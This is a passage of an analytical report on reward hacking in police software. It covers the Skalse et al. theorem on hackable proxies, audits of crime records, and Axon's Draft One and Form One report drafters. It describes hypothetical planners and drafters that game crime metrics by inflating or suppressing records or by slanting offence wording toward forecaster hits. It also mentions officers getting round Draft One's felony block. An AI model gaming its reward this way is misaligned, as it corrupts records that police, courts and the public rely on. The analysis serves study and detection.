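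A reward for falling crime can even favour inflating the crime record at first. If a vendor's contract pays for any fall in recorded crime between the first year and the second, and its planner directs patrols in both, the planner can gain by raising the first year's count. It sends officers to places where they discover 5 extra offences in the first year, for a total of 55, and sends them elsewhere in the second, when the total returns to 50. Recorded crime falls by 9 per cent without any officer writing a false report.

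### Why a safe proxy is hard to find

It might seem that a department could avoid all this by choosing a better measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), prove that the options are very limited. They compare a true reward, which scores what people really want, with a proxy, which is the measure used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

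*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Here *J*₁ is a policy's expected total under the proxy, and *J*₂ is its expected total under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy total but lower the true total. An unhackable proxy can give two policies the same total when one is better under the true reward, but it never gives the worse policy a higher total.

Skalse and colleagues show that if a learner can choose any policy, including policies that pick actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Limiting the learner to policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because the result holds for any set of policies in which the learner can adjust the probabilities of its actions slightly in every direction.

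If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes some policies from others without exactly copying the true ranking. In an invented example, a department wants to prevent burglaries and uses the fall in recorded burglaries as its proxy.

| Monthly plan | Burglaries prevented | Fall in recorded burglaries |
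|---|---|---|
| Car patrols | 0 | 0 |
| Foot patrols | 5 | 0 |
| Fitting better locks | 10 | 10 |

Foot patrols prevent 5 burglaries, but they also encourage residents to report 5 that would otherwise have gone unreported, so the recorded number stays the same. If these three plans are the only options, the proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, although it doesn't measure the benefit of foot patrols.

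The planner could also choose at random each month, fitting locks with a probability of 30 per cent and using car patrols otherwise. On average this prevents 3 burglaries and lowers the recorded number by 3. It scores better on the proxy than foot patrols, which prevent 5. Adding this option therefore makes the proxy hackable, even though the proxy itself is unchanged.

Planners trained by reinforcement learning often choose actions probabilistically, so the stricter result applies to many of them. A department choosing from a short list of plans could instead compare every pair of plans, if it had good estimates of what each one actually achieves. But it needs a proxy because it lacks those estimates.

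The theorem doesn't show that a planner will do any harm. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts even a tiny reversal between two policies, not only a disastrous one. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, because a learner may never find the policies that cause the reversal. Their proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, which simplifies any real city. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting the amount of optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

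### Audits, counting rules and surveys

One way to limit the policies available to the people being scored is to give someone else control of the records. Until about 2013, Washington's police department had a Staff Review Unit, outside the patrol chain of command, that checked whether each offence category matched the officer's account and could send reports back. The department disbanded the unit and never replaced it, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026).

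The inspector general found that past figures would have been easy to change, but did not test whether they were accurate. Some users of the records system could alter the offence category in an approved report without anyone else's approval, and the system did not notify the officer who wrote it. The system logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs.

The department has agreed to set up a new review branch, which it expects to be fully operational by the start of 2027, but it has not agreed to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. It argues that operators give calls only broad labels based on a short conversation, so officers will often reach a different conclusion at the scene. That is true, but the inspector general wants the comparison partly to find calls that never led to a report, which a reviewer who reads only reports can't find.

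In August 2025, a supervisor who thought three calls concerned the same event told a dispatcher to record them under one number. They were three separate burglaries, and the records were corrected only because the dispatcher asked about it. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General treats this as an uncommon mistake, but someone who wanted fewer burglaries recorded could do the same thing deliberately.

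Audits can also change the incentive directly. Suppose a planner with access to the records gains one point for each crime it leaves out, and auditors check a random 5 per cent of calls. If they catch every omission in the calls they check, the penalty must be more than 20 points per omission for the planner to lose points on average by leaving crimes out. The required penalty rises as auditors check fewer calls, and no penalty is large enough if they check none.

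But audits do little about inflation through discovery. In the flagged-box example, all 5 extra offences really happened and the officers recorded them correctly, so an auditor would find nothing wrong.

If the reward leaves out incidents that officers discover, the share inside the boxes goes back to 5 of 50, however many offences patrols find there. The same rule improves a reward for falling crime. Discovered offences no longer lower the planner's score, so it gains nothing by keeping officers away from the drug market. The rule doesn't prevent reclassification or discouraged reporting. It also creates an incentive to manipulate the label "reported by a resident". For example, an officer who sees a drug sale could ask a shopkeeper to phone it in.

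Independent surveys are harder to manipulate than either, but they are slow and expensive. If burglars hit 2 per cent of households in a year, a survey would need about 73,000 households in each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1.8 per cent with a conventional statistical test. No city could afford that for every district, let alone every month. Surveys also leave out murder, because the victims can't be interviewed, and provide little information about offences without a clear victim, such as drug dealing.

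A survey is therefore more useful as an occasional check on the records than as the reward a planner learns from. Hospital admissions for gunshot wounds and automatic gunshot detectors can similarly check the records of shootings, and the House Democrats used both to argue that crime in Washington had really fallen. If recorded assaults fell sharply while hospitals treated as many victims as before, the department would have good reason to examine how its officers were classifying assaults.

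Rewards that count hits or police activity, such as crimes inside flagged boxes, arrests and stops, favour inflating recorded crime. A vendor might count crimes inside flagged boxes because it sells accurate forecasts, and a manager might count arrests or stops to show that officers are busy. A department that wants less crime is more likely to reward a fall in recorded crime or emergency calls, which favours suppressing crime records. With that reward, the greater danger is a planner that keeps robberies out of the records while they continue to happen.

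## Axon Draft One: police reports drafted by a language model

Axon's Draft One uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write the first version of a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. Axon dominates the American market for these cameras. The wording of a report can affect which offence the police record, so Draft One, unlike a patrol planner, might lead police to record a robbery as a lesser offence.

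Axon launched Draft One in April 2024. By July 2026, Axon claimed that 600 American police departments were using the program and had produced 600,000 reports with it, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that 17,000 agencies have Axon contracts, so these departments are a small share of Axon's customers. Phoenix, Arizona, began a 90-day pilot in October 2026.

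Axon has competitors. Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that Mark43's ReportAI transcribes body-camera footage directly into its report-writing program. The US Justice Department's COPS Office describes another product, Truleo's Field Notes. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* presents a third system, which 326 police agencies were piloting when the paper came out in 2025.

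### From a recording to a crime statistic

Suppose a man shoves a woman outside a station, grabs her phone and runs. An officer arrives and takes her account. Force generally makes a theft a robbery, so the classification may depend on whether the report mentions the shove. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process up to the officer's signature, the fourth step below.

1. The camera records the conversation. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and speech recognition turns it into a transcript. If a passing bus drowns out the words "he shoved me", the transcript may leave them out.
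2. The officer selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer can also type or dictate extra details.
3. The language model writes a draft of between about 200 and 800 words. It doesn't use the video, so it can't know about the shove unless somebody mentions it. It also chooses the wording, and "pushed", "bumped into" and "assaulted" could all describe the same contact. Where information is missing, it may leave a gap in brackets.
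4. The officer corrects the draft, fills the gaps and signs a statement that the report matches their recollection. A department can require officers to change at least 10 to 40 per cent of the words. It can also have the software plant absurd errors, such as a spy ring of squirrels, which officers must remove before they can submit the report.
5. The officer or a records clerk settles on an offence code. A checklist from the Mississippi Department of Public Safety shows that the national reporting standard, NIBRS, needs a detailed code for each offence and allows up to ten offences per incident.
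6. The records system supplies the crime statistics and, if the department uses one, a hotspot forecaster.

An officer who heard the woman's account can add the shove back to the report, and a person still decides on the offence. But the software can also influence that decision in ways other than writing the narrative.

When officers use Draft One inside Axon's records system, it also uses what they have already entered elsewhere in the report. By May 2026 Axon was recommending that officers fill in all the other fields first. If an officer has entered "theft", the model may write an account that fits a theft.

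Another Axon product, Form One, suggests entries for the fields themselves, using transcripts and officers' dictation. Axon's *Detailed Use Case Description* (2026) gives "incident_type" as an example field, though it doesn't say whether Form One suggests official offence codes. Officers can accept, edit or ignore each suggestion.

Using both products could weaken an important check. A records clerk can normally catch a wrong offence by comparing it with the narrative. If Form One suggests the wrong incident type and Draft One then writes a narrative around it, the incident type and narrative will match, and the clerk would have to check the recording to find the mistake.

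By default, Draft One does not write reports about felonies or incidents with an arrest, though departments can change this. Robbery is normally a felony, so an officer who wants a draft of a robbery report has a reason to enter a lower charge level. Axon anticipated this, and the software's log shows when somebody changes the details after being blocked. The charge level entered isn't the official offence code, but it is one of the inputs to the draft.

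### Time saved and mistakes made

Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time. In its launch announcement, Axon quoted a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, who reported an 82 per cent drop in time spent writing reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man’s hand*, tested the claim in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that officers who used Draft One were not meaningfully faster at writing reports.

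Barter, a lieutenant in the department, told Proof News that officers probably lost any time savings to checking and correcting the drafts, and that they still had to enter data by hand. They felt more efficient anyway, and he thinks this was because the work took less thought.

That finding casts doubt on Axon's figures. The company claims about 300,000 hours saved over 600,000 reports, or half an hour per report, but the estimate comes from customer surveys. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because they had not found significant time savings.

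The Manchester trial covered one department and measured only speed. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes a later study of quality in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One. The officers couldn't tell which reports were written with AI, but they gave those reports lower marks for accuracy. The estimated effect would move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

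A difference that large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time if Draft One had no effect. Because the researchers tested several qualities, one such result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only one. The result also reflects how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not whether they matched what happened.

In Axon's own double-blind study, Draft One did at least as well as officers on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, but these criteria don't include accuracy.

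*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test in which an officer in Australia used Draft One on an old case. The resulting report contained a claim that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage she said there had been no threats. Such an error is worrying because it is plausible and makes the incident more serious. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* mentions an AI report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer had shape-shifted, but an officer is unlikely to sign a report with such an obvious error by mistake.

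Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested Form One for seven months, and officers complained that it often got simpler facts wrong, such as names and number plates. One said that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that the product was still in early access and that the company was using the feedback to improve it.

There is much less evidence about charges. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) argues that an omission or addition by a language model could weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one. It also notes that officers leave things out without AI, and that using a tool might make them more alert to omissions. These are reasonable predictions, but none of the studies above measured whether drafts change the charges prosecutors bring or the offence codes police record, which are what matter for crime statistics.

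### Missing drafts and new laws

Comparing Draft One's drafts with the reports officers submit would help show whether the software changes what police record. For most of the product's history this was impossible, because Draft One didn't keep the drafts.

EFF (2025) reviewed police emails, policies, software settings and Axon's manuals, and concluded that Axon had designed the product to avoid scrutiny. When an officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the window, the draft disappeared. If the report contained a false statement, nobody could tell afterwards whether the officer or the software had written it. Some departments couldn't list the reports that officers had written with Draft One.

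An Axon product manager defended the design by saying that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's work, whereas Axon's software writes a version that the officer then changes. EFF's argument is stronger because the software's original wording, unlike a sentence an officer wrote and deleted, could be evidence of an error that occurs in thousands of reports.

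Axon has since added an option to keep the original drafts (in December 2025, according to its guide). The option is off by default and saves only the first draft. A department that turns it on can compare that draft with the final report, and it can now also produce a department-wide list of Draft One use.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI, though it hopes to rely on them in the near future. DonanımHaber reports that the office's concerns include mixed-up witness names and mentions of officers who weren't at the scene. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief from an organisation of prosecutors, points out that the vendors' methods are proprietary, so neither police nor courts can inspect them.

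Ferguson explains in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that a police report can become the basis of a prosecution. Two states now regulate how police use AI to write reports. Utah requires the report to disclose the use of AI and its author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California also requires disclosure, and police there must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. California departments that use Draft One therefore have to save the drafts, either with Axon's new option or in some other way.

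### How a draft could reach a forecast

Most hotspot forecasting programs are trained on the type, place and time of each offence, as PredPol was. They don't use the narratives in police reports, so a draft can affect their forecasts only by changing one of these details, most likely the type. If the taking of the woman's phone is recorded as a theft rather than a robbery, a program that forecasts robberies won't have it in its data.

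Even a common error might make little difference to the forecasts. If errors in the drafts kept one robbery in ten out of the data for every block, the ranking of the blocks would stay roughly the same. Errors matter more if they are concentrated in certain places, and there are reasons to expect that. Customers have reported that Draft One performs worse in loud environments, and according to Axon's guide, it supports only English.

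Suppose a noisy block by the station has 12 robberies a year and a quiet block by the park has 10. If the drafts leave out the robber's use of force in a quarter of the station cases and nobody corrects them, the records will show 9 robberies by the station. The park block will then rank higher, and patrols may go there.

Police have also considered giving the narratives directly to forecasting software. In 2014 and 2015, the New York Police Department was building its own forecasting program. Internal notes from Evan Levine, the department's director of analytics, list "Pulling key words from 61 narratives" as future work. A 61 is the department's complaint report. The notes don't show that the department ever did this.

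They do show that a test version of its shooting forecast used details recorded about each shooting, such as its main motive and whether it involved a gang or a domestic dispute. This version's ten highest-ranked boxes in each precinct contained 20 per cent of shootings, compared with 14.7 per cent for the version in use. The test version also used emergency calls, seasonal patterns and automatically tuned weights, so the improvement may have had little to do with those details. Still, the test shows that forecasters can use the kind of field that software such as Form One might fill in.

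A forecaster that relied on keywords could also rate a precinct as more violent as soon as officers there started using Draft One, if the software tends to write "forcibly" where they used to write "grabbed".

### The drafter against the five conditions

Draft One has some control because it can affect what officers record about an incident. It could change how serious the recorded crimes look. But it needs a recording or an officer's description to work from, and it doesn't send officers anywhere, so it couldn't fill the records with incidents found on patrol, as a patrol planner could.

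Whether Draft One has a live score depends on what Axon does with officers' corrections. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) on its Edit Analysis project says a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the changes, including added details about charges. Axon uses these summaries to improve the product. For Form One, Axon checks whether each suggestion matched the officer's final entry, and in August 2026 it proposed collecting the names of the fields where officers had accepted suggestions. Axon says the project is for analysis only and doesn't change how the live product behaves.

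A third Axon product, Redaction Assistant, covers up faces and number plates in videos. Its *FAQ* says that users' corrections serve as a training signal for the models. Axon doesn't describe training Draft One or Form One this way, so for those two the selection seems to happen in a slow outer loop, in which people read the results and decide what to change.

Such a loop could still favour a version that produces less accurate records, because a suggestion can influence the final entry that Axon checks it against. Imagine two versions of Form One that each suggest the right incident type in 80 reports out of 100. Officers let half of the first version's mistakes stand because they are plausible, but correct all of the second's because they are obvious. The final entries then match the first version's suggestions in 90 reports and the second's in 80. If Axon chose by this measure, it would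 keep the first version, even though that version leaves ten wrong entries in the records and the second leaves none.

This requires only a short horizon, since an officer usually accepts or rejects a suggestion soon after seeing it. Learning would also be much easier than for a patrol planner, because 600,000 reports would provide plenty of examples of which wording officers keep, whereas a change in patrols can take years to evaluate.

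Training the model on officers' acceptance wouldn't clearly push recorded crime up or down. It would reward drafts that officers are willing to sign, and those might describe fewer offences if each extra offence means more fields to fill in. The effect could be clearer if Axon also trained the model on supervisors' approval. In a department under pressure to lower its robbery figures, supervisors might send back reports that mention a shove and approve those that don't. The model would then learn to leave the shove out, without anyone telling an officer to falsify a report.

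A drafter can also distort the records without any incentive to do so. The ACLU (2024) warns that extra training on certain types of police report could bias how a model writes about unusual incidents. A model trained mostly on robbery reports might make a simple theft sound like a robbery, whether or not this improved its score. Another Axon tool rates the transcripts used to train and test products such as Draft One. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, the rating reflects how natural and human-like a transcript appears, so a transcript that left out the shove could still rate highly.

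A department's decision to buy the software is another possible outer loop. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) lists arrests among the things Phoenix will measure in its pilot, along with overtime, response times and the time spent on reports. If the city treated more arrests as a success, a rise in arrests during the pilot would make it more likely to keep the software. But the rise would most likely come from officers having more time for patrol, and a single decision after 90 days is very weak selection.

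### Training a drafter and a forecaster together

No company is publicly known to sell a report drafter and a crime forecaster that are both trained on the same outcome. Axon has some of the parts of such a system. The contents list of the April 2026 release notes for its records system includes both Draft One and the submission of national crime statistics (Axon, 2026). The same month, Axon announced tools for live video, emergency calls and searching police data, and described a platform connecting them, but did not announce a crime forecaster (Axon, 2026).

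If a vendor did build such a product, its effect on the records would depend on the outcome it rewarded.

| Shared outcome | What the drafter could learn | Likely effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts the draft | Write what officers will sign without much editing | No consistent direction |
| Prosecutor files charges | Include facts that support a charge and leave out those that weaken it | More serious offences |
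| Crime occurs where the forecaster predicted it | Describe incidents in flagged boxes as the predicted offence | More recorded crime inside the boxes |

The last of these comes closest to the thought experiment. In an invented city, police record 40 robberies in a month, 4 of them inside the boxes that the forecaster flagged for robbery, which gives it a score of 10 per cent. Inside the same boxes there are also 5 phone thefts in which the thief made slight contact with the victim. If the drafts mention the contact and officers record all 5 as robberies, the boxes contain 9 of 45 robberies, and the score doubles to 20 per cent without any change in patrols or in the amount of crime.

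All five conditions could hold here. The drafts influence the offence codes, and the codes determine the hits. The reward could arrive as soon as the police file the report, so the software wouldn't need to plan ahead. It would have thousands of incidents to learn from, and recording more robberies inside the boxes would raise the score.

But the training must favor wording in the drafts that leads to more hits. A vendor could do this with reinforcement learning, or by trying several pairs of drafter and forecaster in different cities and keeping the pair with the most hits. If the vendor trained the drafter only to match officers' reports and the forecaster only to fit past records, sharing a database would create a feedback loop between them but no incentive to describe thefts as robberies.

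An auditor might struggle to spot the problem, because every sentence in the 5 reports could be true, including the one saying that the thief touched the victim. The software would distort the record by mentioning slight contact inside the boxes and leaving it out elsewhere. A department could check for this by giving the software the same recording twice, once with an address inside a flagged box and once with an address outside, and seeing whether the shove appears in both drafts. It would need to repeat this with many recordings, since a language model may write different drafts even from identical input.
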